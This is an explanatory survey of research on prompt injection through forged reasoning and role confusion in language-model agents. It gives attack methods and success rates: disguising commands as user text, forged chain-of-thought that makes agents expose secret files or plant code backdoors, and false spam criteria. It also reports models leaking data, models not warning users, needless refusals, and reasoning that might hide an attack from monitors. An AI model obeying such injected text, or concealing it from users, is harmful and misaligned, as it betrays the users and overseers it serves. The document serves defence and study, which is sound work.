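Real conversations would make poor training data for such a probe because text labeled as reasoning nearly always sounds like reasoning. The probe could learn to detect the style, the label or both, and nobody could tell which.

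For each model, the researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put every passage under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. The words are the same under every label, so the probe can't use them to tell the labels apart. The researchers left out the label tokens, and added random filler where needed to stop the probe from relying on a token's position.

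For a token *t* with activations hₜ, the probe gives each role *r* a probability:

P(r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · hₜ + bₛ)

The sum runs over all the roles, and the probe learns the weights w and the constants b during training. The researchers call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness" and the probability of the user role "Userness." The probe has learned only how a label changes the activations, so it should respond to style only if style changes them in much the same way.

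### When the label and the style disagree

CoTness responds to style. Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included the model's reasoning. With the correct labels, the reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. When they removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%.

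They then put user messages from 200 real conversations under a tool label, as happens when a web page contains a command written in a user's voice:

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

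If the label decided the matter, the middle column would be close to zero. The label does have some effect, but a small one.

Position seems to be the strongest cue for system text. On gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored almost 100% on the system role, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

The evidence about reasoning is narrower than the evidence about user text. The result for mislabelled reasoning comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, while the comparison across all four models covers user and assistant text. Ye and colleagues later noted in a write-up that fewer models separate reasoning cleanly from the other roles, and that gpt-oss-20b does so especially well. The four models also have only 20 to 120 billion parameters. Finally, a linear probe finds only information that lies along straight directions in the activations,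 so a model could encode the true label more accurately in a form that the probe misses.

### Does confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning in the same conversations, probably because the forgeries exaggerate the style. Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 forgeries, original and reworded, by CoTness. Forgeries in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 90% in the highest-scoring group.

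They also removed one feature of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax turned into normal prose | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style removed | 20% | 10% |

Replacing one two-word phrase cut the success rate by 19 percentage points. The paper attributes these results to gpt-oss-20b, but 61% is the average for all six models, and elsewhere the paper reports a rate above 80% for gpt-oss-20b. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

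To test ordinary injections, the researchers put the same command in 212 different frames of surrounding text. Some frames attributed the command to the user or a tool, some copied another model's message format, and some gave no source. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% where the command's Userness was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Userness still predicted success among frames that attributed the command to the same role. In the fitted model, each 0.1 increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

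This evidence doesn't prove that role confusion causes the compliance. Mogford compares the problem to a thermometer, which predicts who is ill even though cooling it cures nobody. Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and got results in the same direction, then tried to change the model's internal representation of the text without changing the text itself.

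Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on the attacks, but the method may have been too weak, because pushing them along a direction Mogford built specifically to change compliance also had little effect. Replacing the activations of a forgery with those of its reworded version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it by as much. Mogford also found that CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries written in the same style, and that about 95% of the internal difference between original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions the probe uses.

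Charles Ye replied that the probe measures a consequence of role perception, so altering what it measures need not change behaviour. Ye considers the experiment with the fixed command better evidence. In that experiment, whatever changed with the frame also resembled the effect of a real user label and made the model comply, and it is hard to think of anything other than role perception that does all this. Ye conceded that the experiment with reworded forgeries is harder to interpret, because rewording changes many things at once.

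This argument is fairly convincing for commands disguised as user text. For forged reasoning, the experiments show that style has a large effect, but they don't establish whether what the probe measures explains that effect.

### Labels can still matter

Other experiments suggest that labels matter as well as style. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, gave models a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and changed only the role it appeared under. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B adopted the statement about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared in a user message, a tool result or a stored memory.

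The label may have had so much influence because a bare sum has almost no style. The study used only 30 problems per condition, and Qwen2.5-72B is an older model whose "thoughts" were tagged passages in its ordinary turn. Still, the result shows how much models rely on the reasoning role when nothing else distinguishes two texts.

Models also differ in which attacks work on them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* reports that fake message boundaries worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading wording hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to the wording.

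### Forgeries in the target's own style

Illendula and colleagues tested both cues on newer and mostly larger models. In their customer-database experiment, which used 150 fictional customers, they tried each of 100 short forgeries ten times with think tags and ten times without on each of three models, for a total of 6,000 trials. The models refused every request for the data that did not include a forgery.

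The forgeries imitated no particular model and succeeded in only 9% to 12% of trials per model, with and without tags combined. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the tags made the most difference to forgeries that exploited the structure of the model's output, raising their success rate from 1.2% to 17.5%. This is odd because the GLM-5 generation separates reasoning from answers differently. The researchers suggest that the model may still respond to a format it no longer uses. If so, a filter that looks only for a model's current markers would miss other markers that work.

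In some trials, the model wrote that it was probably under attack but still leaked the protected data in its reasoning.

The second experiment consisted of 1,200 runs in which an agent had to summarise a business document. Text hidden in the document was intended to make the agent either open a connection that exposed secret files or add a backdoor to a code project. This text was written as ordinary instructions, as reasoning in the target model's own style, or as reasoning in another model's style. Each combination had 50 runs, and the table shows how often the agent completed the malicious task.

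| Target and hidden text | Connection, tags | Connection, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, its own reasoning | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, its own reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Either model, ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

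The ordinary instructions, which described the malicious task as a security exercise, failed in all 400 runs. Forged reasoning aimed at the same actions succeeded in up to half of the runs. Different wording might have made the ordinary instructions more effective, since plain injections have succeeded in other studies.

Agents were also less likely to tell the user about forged reasoning than about ordinary instructions. They mentioned the ordinary instructions in their final answer in at least 82% of runs, but mentioned forged reasoning in only 0% to 32% of runs when it was in the target's own style and had tags around it. GLM-5.2 never mentioned the forged reasoning in the connection task, even though the attack succeeded only 16% of the time, so users often get no warning of failed attacks either.

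The experiment can't separate the effects of style and content. To get text in a model's own style, the researchers openly asked the model to do the malicious task and copied its reasoning. That reasoning also contained the model's own plan for the task, which may suit its habits and abilities better than another model's plan would. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed its own reasoning more often because of the style, the plan or both. Researchers would need to test the same plan written in both styles to find out.

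The effect of the tags is easier to interpret, because the text inside them stayed the same. On MiniMax-M2.5, the tags made the attack about five times as successful. Ye and colleagues' forgeries needed no tags, which may be because the two studies used different models. In both studies, the text's true label had too little influence to stop the attack.

### What stripping the tags achieves

Removing the tags prevented most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded on MiniMax-M2.5. In some conditions, it also made the agent more likely to warn the user. For example, when GLM-5.2 read MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning in the connection task, removing the tags cut the share of runs without a warning from 92% to 22%.

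This kind of filter would not have stopped Ye and colleagues' forgeries, which had no tags to remove, so operators who use one should still expect some forged reasoning to get through.

Illendula and colleagues also recommend testing each deployed model with forgeries in its own style, because results from one model are a poor guide to another. They suggest that organisations not disclose which model they use. This might help a little, but tagged reasoning from GLM-5.2 still worked on MiniMax-M2.5 in 14% to 20% of runs. An attacker can also try the styles of the most popular models.

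### The cost of distrusting reasoning

A developer could train a model to distrust any text that sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery would then have to distrust both. It would recheck conclusions it had just reached, and attackers could keep rewording their forgeries until the model accepted one.

Another concern is that training a model to discount its reasoning could make it harder to monitor. Suppose an agent concludes in its reasoning that it should leave a file alone. If the agent normally acts on its reasoning, a monitor can expect the file to survive. If it has been trained to discount its reasoning, it may delete the file anyway. A defence meant to protect the integrity of the reasoning could therefore make it less faithful, and so a poorer guide to what the agent will do.

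The same problem affects other roles. An agent that refuses every request to upload a file is safe from injected upload commands, but it also refuses its user's requests.

Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the leading proprietary models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust their own. On LessWrong, Charles Ye reports that models that notice tampering with prefilled text also tend to resist prompt injection, and suspects that heavy training against attacks causes both. Ye describes this as anecdotal, and outsiders can't easily check it because the proprietary models hide their raw reasoning.

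*The Self-Correction Illusion* offers some indirect evidence that general distrust doesn't reliably help a model catch false statements in its reasoning. When asked to audit its reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B pointed out a false statement there in 17% of cases. The rate fell to 3% when the prompt instead warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and to zero when the warning was about arithmetic. Moving the statement into a memory block raised the rate to 70%. The model often recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the error, so the warnings may have done less harm than these figures suggest, and training could work better than a warning in the prompt.

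Some scepticism is also useful in a reasoning model, which has to notice its own mistakes, but it is hard to direct that scepticism at the right text. The software that assembles the input has a record of where every passage came from, and *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* points out that even a very small network could identify the role by looking back to the last real control token. Models don't learn this safer rule because style and apparent structure usually indicate the role reliably enough in training.

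## Training and isolating a model against injected reasoning

Even if a model correctly identifies which text came from an untrusted source, that text can still mislead it. For example, a spam filter has to base its verdict on the contents of the email. An attacker can exploit this by including a false rule for what counts as spam, without giving the model any instructions.

### False criteria for a judgement

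*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) gives the example of a spam email that contains no links. Its sender adds a note saying that only emails with active links currently count as spam. The spam filter still does the job its operator gave it, but it applies the sender's rule and lets the email through.

Tests of this kind of attack used 1,000 emails, 1,000 toxic or harmless Wikipedia comments, and 2,000 positive or negative film reviews. The injected text stated one or two false criteria, followed by forged reasoning that applied them and reached the wrong verdict. An attack succeeded if it reversed a judgement the model had originally got right.

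Five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters each served as both attacker and target. When Qwen3-30B wrote the criteria, the attack succeeded 78% to 93% of the time on Qwen3-4B, depending on the task, and 94% to 96% of the time on Gemma-3-27B. Some models resisted the attack much better on particular tasks, such as gpt-oss-20b on toxic comments, but every model had at least one task where the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

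Without the forged reasoning, the false criteria succeeded only 46% to 58% of the time on Gemma. The attacker didn't need examples of the target's real email, since criteria drawn from 1,000 artificial messages worked 98% of the time.

To test whether the model still followed its operator, the researchers added harmless instructions to the system text, such as a request for output in JSON. Gemma followed that request 98% of the time under the false criteria, but at most 49% under attacks that ordered a particular verdict. A monitor that only checks whether the model is still doing its assigned task would therefore miss the false criteria.

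The injected text included a request for step-by-step reasoning and tags that labelled the criteria as an instruction, so some of the attack's success may come from role confusion.

### Warnings, reminders and repeated instructions

The simplest defences only change the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried warning the model that malicious users may try to change the instructions, reminding it more briefly not to obey commands in the data, and repeating the task after the data. The table gives attack success rates on Gemma-3-27B. The direct-order attack imitates a completed answer and then tells the model to output the wrong label.

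| Attack and task | No defence | Warning | Reminder | Repeated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False criteria, comments | 94% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| False criteria, reviews | 94% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| False criteria, spam | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Direct order, comments | 100% | 26% | 66% | 100% |
| Direct order, reviews | 100% | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| Direct order, spam | 100% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

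The warning worked fairly well against direct orders but did nothing against false criteria, which don't look like commands. Repeating the task didn't help with either. On Qwen3-4B, the best of these defences reduced the success rate of false criteria by less than 9 percentage points.

Putting the real criteria in the trusted instructions did not prevent this in the comments task. The prompt defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, hateful or threatening, among other things, and the false criteria still succeeded 94% of the time.

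### The instruction hierarchy

Training can make a model more likely to put its operator's instructions first. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, and the ranking of roles in harmony follows it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express it as a rule about sets. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that role *i* allows. Starting with the highest role, the model should compute:

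Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response remains

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower role can therefore narrow the model's choice of responses but can't overrule a higher role. If the system text forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

The rule offers less protection against false criteria. If the operator asks only whether an email is spam, the sender's claim that spam must contain links conflicts with no instruction, so the rule would not exclude it. The model would have to reject the claim under harmony's separate rule that tool results are only information. If the operator has defined spam, the claim conflicts with that definition, and a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would ignore the claim.

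Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour into GPT-5-Mini using simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a password secret. A second model wrote conflicting messages and revised them until they succeeded against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and GPT-5-Mini failed these if it refused. Leaving these tasks out of training lowered its helpfulness score from 77% to 61%.

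Paid human attackers, who could keep revising their attempts, succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the trained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the success rate to 7%. The model became only slightly less useful. Its scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same, but its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

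Repeating the higher-ranking instruction helped the original model. On the trained model, prompt changes and similar add-ons improved robustness only a little and reduced ability by more, and some made both worse.

### Structured queries and preference training

StruQ, an early training defence, puts untrusted data in its own type of message and trains the model to follow only instructions outside that message. SecAlign adds preference training, which shows the model an injected input and teaches it to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the attacker's.

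With y₊ as the answer to the user and y₋ as the answer to the attacker, the training minimises:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x₀)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x₀)])

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy of the original. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. In SecAlign, x₀ is the same as x, so training compares the model with how the original behaves under the same attack.

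Early tests of both methods found attack success rates near zero, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the methods were less effective on more varied prompts. An improved version, described in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), again did well against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, it lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 27% to 2%.

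Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found that this protection mostly disappears when the attacker can adapt. They made two changes to the training. They set x₀ to the input without the injection, so that the model stays close to how the original behaves when nobody is attacking it. They also trained on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example. The results on Qwen3.6-27B were:

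| Measure | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, success of fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, success within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, success of strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, training against stronger attacks alone reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 94% to 61%, and adding the new comparison reduced it to 13%.

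The main drawback for reasoning models is that Chen and colleagues turned reasoning off in these experiments. But they also used their stronger examples in SecOPD, a method meant for reasoning models. With reasoning on, SecOPD's own examples lowered the success rate on DTaP from 52% to 48%, while the stronger examples lowered it to 16%. Neither experiment tested reasoning forged in the target's own style. The training also assumes that text can't escape from the data message, so it doesn't replace the tokenizer fixes.

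Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, a project's README file listed unrelated code as a requirement for the tests to pass. The model wrote and ran that code, and also fixed the problem the user had asked about. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

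False criteria are a similar problem, and the older methods defend against them unevenly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, false criteria succeeded 47% to 59% of the time against StruQ, compared with 11% to 18% for the direct order. Against SecAlign, they succeeded 15% of the time on comments, 23% on reviews and 55% on spam. SecAlign's preference training evidently helps on some tasks, even though its examples contain commands rather than false rules.

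Strong resistance can also make a model less useful. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must change their plans based on what they read, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83%. They attribute much of Claude's lower score to needless refusals. Their own model completed 72%, the same as before training.

### Training the model to keep its own reasoning

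In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) train a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They began with models trained to resist malicious follow-up messages from a user. When they put the same attacks in retrieved documents, the attacks' average success rate rose from 18% to 53%. A model can apparently learn to distrust one source without becoming more careful about others.

TRACER therefore treats the channel as something to vary during training. The attack can arrive as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another agent, and the developer chooses which of these to include. Each training example has three steps:

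1. The model solves a problem without interference.
2. It receives text through one of the chosen channels. The text may give a false answer, order the model to ignore its work, or offer a different chain of reasoning.
3. The model reasons again and gives a new answer.

The reward depends on the second answer and the reasoning behind it:

r = 0.25 r(answer) + 0.25 r(steps) + 0.20 r(anchors) + 0.20 r(evidence) + 0.10 r(length)

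The first two terms reward a correct answer and valid steps. The anchor term rewards the model for keeping statements from its original reasoning, and the length term discourages padding.

The evidence term depends on whether the new text is valid. Suppose the problem is to count the pencils in three boxes of 12. If the model first answers 36 and a document gives the wrong answer, 30, the model earns a reward for staying with 36. If it first answers 32 and a document contains a valid correction, it earns a reward for changing its answer, which discourages it from ignoring everything it reads.

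A further part of the training aligns the reasoning under attack with the original reasoning. At each position in the anchor statements, it adds the loss:

ℓ = α KL(p⁰ ‖ pᶜ) − (1 − α) log pᶜ(z⁰)

Here p⁰ and pᶜ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the attack, and KL measures how much they differ. The last term encourages the model to write the original token, z⁰, and α sets the balance between the two terms. This loss applies only if the first answer was correct and the new text is invalid, because otherwise it would teach the model to keep its mistakes.

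Mishra and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, mostly with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They counted an attack as successful if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On retrieved documents, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 6.1%. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered the rate to 21.3%, the full reward lowered it to 13.8%, and aligning the reasoning accounted for the rest of the improvement.

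The protection still depended on which channels the training included:

| Model and training | Follow-up | Document | Tool result | Agent message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% |
| 3B, documents | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| 3B, tool results | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| 3B, documents and tool results | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| 7B, none | 9.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 16.8% |
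| 7B, documents (one pass) | 5.2% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 8.5% |

Training on documents gave the strongest protection against attacks in documents, while training on tool results gave more even protection. Reworded attacks in documents succeeded 10% of the time against the document-trained 3B model, and attacks designed with the defence in mind succeeded 24%.

The average success rate understates how vulnerable the model is to injected reasoning. False answers succeeded 3.4% of the time and explicit orders 2.3%, both below the average, so the remaining type, which replaces the model's reasoning with a different chain, must have succeeded more often than either.

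Grade-school maths is also an easy setting for this defence because each problem has one correct answer, which the model can work out again from the question. It can't recalculate whether an email is spam, because that depends on a convention that an attacker can misstate. In the main test, the model had solved the problem before it saw the attack, whereas a real agent often has to read a document before it can start. Mishra and colleagues partly addressed this with documents that contained both useful evidence and an injection. The trained model answered correctly 83% of the time when the evidence was clean, and adding the injection changed 14% of those answers, compared with 58% for the original model.

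Aligning the reasoning might teach a model to write reasoning that looks undisturbed even when an attack has influenced its answer, which would make the attack harder for a monitor to detect. The study doesn't examine this possibility. In mathematics, the reward for correct answers discourages this behavior, but many tasks have no answer key on which to base such a reward.

### Marking the source of every token

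A model trained to respect roles doesn't necessarily learn to recognise them. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the instruction hierarchy, then inserted an instruction to ignore a restriction. When the instruction came from the system text, where it had authority, training raised the refusal rate from 74% to 99.2%. When it came from the user, the model refused 100% of the time before training and 99.8% after. The model had apparently learned to reject the wording wherever it appeared.

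In other experiments, Llama-3-8B was trained on examples that contained no attacks, so it couldn't memorise what attacks look like. It learned other shortcuts instead. It treated certain tasks, such as grammar checking, as instructions no matter who asked for them, and it treated whatever came first as the system's instruction. Putting a few general sentences before the important instruction reduced accuracy on one password-checking test from 100% to below 50%.

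More varied examples reduced each shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expected new ones to appear. They therefore changed the position numbers that tell a model the order of its tokens. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token normally has position *k* + 1. They moved it to *k* + 1 + *d*, with *d* set to 256 or 512, to put a gap between the roles. On one set of attacks meant to extract the system text, Llama's resistance rate rose from 33% to 62%. On a set meant to take over the task, it rose only from 33% to 37%.

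Another approach changes the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for the token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and changes each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). The word "delete" then has different embeddings in an instruction and a web page. The software that assembles the input chooses which embedding to use, so an attacker can't change that choice by imitating a style.

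Zverev and colleagues trained six older models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. Compared with a standard design that marked data with special tokens and a prompt, rotation lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Adding a learned vector made almost no difference on average. When the researchers took a rotated model and gave injected text the embeddings used for instructions, the attack success rate nearly doubled, which is good evidence that the rotation itself was protecting the model.

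The role signal can fade as it passes through the model's layers. In one Llama model, either method let a simple classifier separate instructions from data perfectly at the start, but in later layers the learned vector made them no easier to separate than the standard design did. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) similarly argues against supplying the signal only at the input.

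Marking every token is a promising answer to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe, because forged reasoning in a web page would be marked as data throughout. But ASIDE has only two roles, and its tests involve only a single exchange. It would need another rotation for the model's own reasoning, and these studies don't show that a reasoning model would learn to rely on it. It also requires further training and access to the model's weights. Even perfect marking wouldn't help a spam filter determine which statements in an email are true.

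### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if it processes instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. Training could still bring large improvements, but the result is a good reason to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

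CaMeL, a framework from 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it builds on an earlier design by Willison that already separated planning from reading. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total on the latest invoice to a colleague, Priya:

1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the total and email it to Priya.
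2. The interpreter runs the program. It gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the total.
3. The interpreter stores the total with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

Forged reasoning in the invoice about sending files to a stranger may mislead the second model. But that model can't send anything, and the planner never reads the invoice, so the forgery can't add a step to the program. The labels protect against a different attack, in which the attacker changes a value but not the plan. For example, if the user had asked the agent to reply to the address on the invoice, the policy could stop the agent from sending confidential data there.

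The policy doesn't depend on any model's reasoning, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls that reasoning. Rahman and Kim's log of completed safety checks relies on the same principle. An operator can apply this principle without adopting the whole framework, for example by not allowing an agent that summarises web pages to send email.

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Performance is likely to suffer more on tasks where the agent can't know the steps in advance. A planner can prepare for a condition the user mentions, such as buying different shoes if a pair is rated below 4.0, but it can't plan how to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, because it isn't allowed to read them. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a strict policy will block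 some legitimate actions.

Isolation doesn't correct a false judgement either. In a spam filter built this way, the second model would still read the sender's false rule and could return "not spam", which is a valid value. The interpreter can limit the effect of the mistake to an unwanted email in the inbox, and prevent the email from making the agent open an attachment or forward the user's messages.

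## Detecting forged reasoning before the model acts on it

The software that assembles a model's input has a record of each passage's source, and a detector can compare that record with the role the model internally assigns to the passage. If the model internally represents part of a web page as the user's words or as its own reasoning, the detector flags it. The detector doesn't need to classify the passage as malicious or have examples of earlier attacks.

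### How often hosted models mistake the source

Such mistakes are still common. Ezra Edelman and colleagues measured them in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), using tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. Models refuse some of these tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers first had the user make each request directly. They then put the same request in a tool result, with fake control tokens that made it look like a new message from the user.

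| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 probably doesn't follow forged requests more often than real ones, since the difference is within the margin of error. But even the most resistant model followed forged requests almost two-thirds as often as real ones.

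The attacker in these tests could put any characters into the tool result, but the tokenizer encoded them all as ordinary text. AgentDojo's usual formatting, which escapes some characters, stopped the attack on Claude Opus 5 but not on GPT-5.4. When Edelman and colleagues used JSON tool results with escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the attack worked on both models, with ratios of about 83%. In a separate set of 24 mostly everyday tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

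These results are hard to reconcile with the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), in which Anthropic reports that injections in coding tasks succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts. But Anthropic's test used an attacker tuned on earlier models, while Edelman and colleagues targeted one specific weakness.

### Why training against one cue leaves the other open

To find out which cues models rely on, Edelman and colleagues showed them a conversation, picked a snippet that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. In the content version, they merged several real messages into one, so a user's words might appear in a tool result with no fake markers around them. In the structure version, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of its sender, and put imitation control tokens around part of it. In this test, Gemini 3.6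 Flash was fooled by fake boundaries, and GPT-5.4 more often by misleading wording. The results also changed with the phrasing of the question, so exactly how much the models rely on each cue is uncertain.

The researchers then trained a tiny two-layer model to see how these habits develop. They trained it first on mostly unlabelled text, then on conversations with real control tokens, and finally on conversations in which some messages had misleading content but the correct reply still followed the label. After the second stage, misleading content fooled the model but fake boundaries did not; after the third, the reverse was true. An attack that combined the two worked after both stages.

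A model that the researchers constructed by hand shows how this can happen. To work out who spoke last, it gives each position *j* in the conversation a score and reads the role at the highest-scoring position:

S(j) = κj + β[n(j) + r(j) + ηf(j)]

Here n(j) is 1 if the token is a role name such as "user" or "tool", and r(j) and f(j) show whether a real or a fake start marker comes just before it. The constant κ gives more weight to recent positions, and β sets the weight of the role cues. With η = 0 the model ignores fake markers, and with η = 1 it treats them the same as real ones. The last two stages of training contained no fake markers, so f(j) was always zero, both settings gave identical predictions, and the model could not learn from those stages to prefer the safe setting, η = 0.

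Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on the snippet question gave a similar result. The table shows how often each version identified the source correctly on attacks it had not seen in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
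| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36% | 100% |

A developer could train against both cues, but an attacker might then find a third. A detector that reads the model's mistake directly doesn't depend on which cue caused it.

### Probes trained on random tokens

The simplest way to learn which role a model has assigned to a passage is to ask it. Edelman and colleagues had the user quote part of a tool result and ask, in effect, "Did I send this to you?" Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B answered incorrectly for every injected passage and correctly for every clean one, so the check detected every injection with no false positives. But when the attacker added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, the check detected none of the injections on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. It also requires an extra model call each time.

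The researchers therefore turned to role probes, which, like those of Ye and colleagues, read the model's activations. They trained theirs on whole conversations rather than single messages. They kept the control tokens and role labels genuine but filled the messages with random tokens, so the probes could not use style or topic to tell the roles apart.

For each token *t* in a tool result, with activations hₜ, the probe estimates how likely it is that the model treats the token as tool output. The whole result gets the score of its most suspicious token:

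score = maxₜ [1 − P(tool | hₜ)]

The detector raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. The score is a maximum because an attacker could lower an average by hiding the injection in a long stretch of harmless text.

The researchers tested the probes on 2,156 clean runs and conversations and on thousands of attacks, counting only attacks that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight tries. At a threshold that flagged none of the clean examples, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks on both models. The best of more than 100 probes built using Ye and colleagues' method did worse, as did classifiers trained directly on realistic injections, especially those trained without imitation control tokens.

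The probes add very little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, but using them requires access to those activations, which ordinary API customers don't have. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because zero false positives in 2,156 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, and the threshold was set using the same samples.

### Would these probes catch forged reasoning?

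The published tests cover forged user turns and faked conversations but not forged reasoning specifically, so they don't show whether the probe can detect it. The probe separates tool output from text written by the user or the model. It might well flag reasoning-style text in a web page, since it responds to assistant text inside tool results. But it can't be expected to flag forged reasoning in the user's own message, because it puts user and assistant text in the same class. Detecting that would require another probe, trained to separate reasoning from user text.

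The high CoTness that Ye and colleagues found for forged reasoning on gpt-oss-20b is some evidence that such a probe could work. They didn't measure how many harmless messages a detector based on this would flag, and it would probably flag a user who pastes in a model's old reasoning to ask about it.

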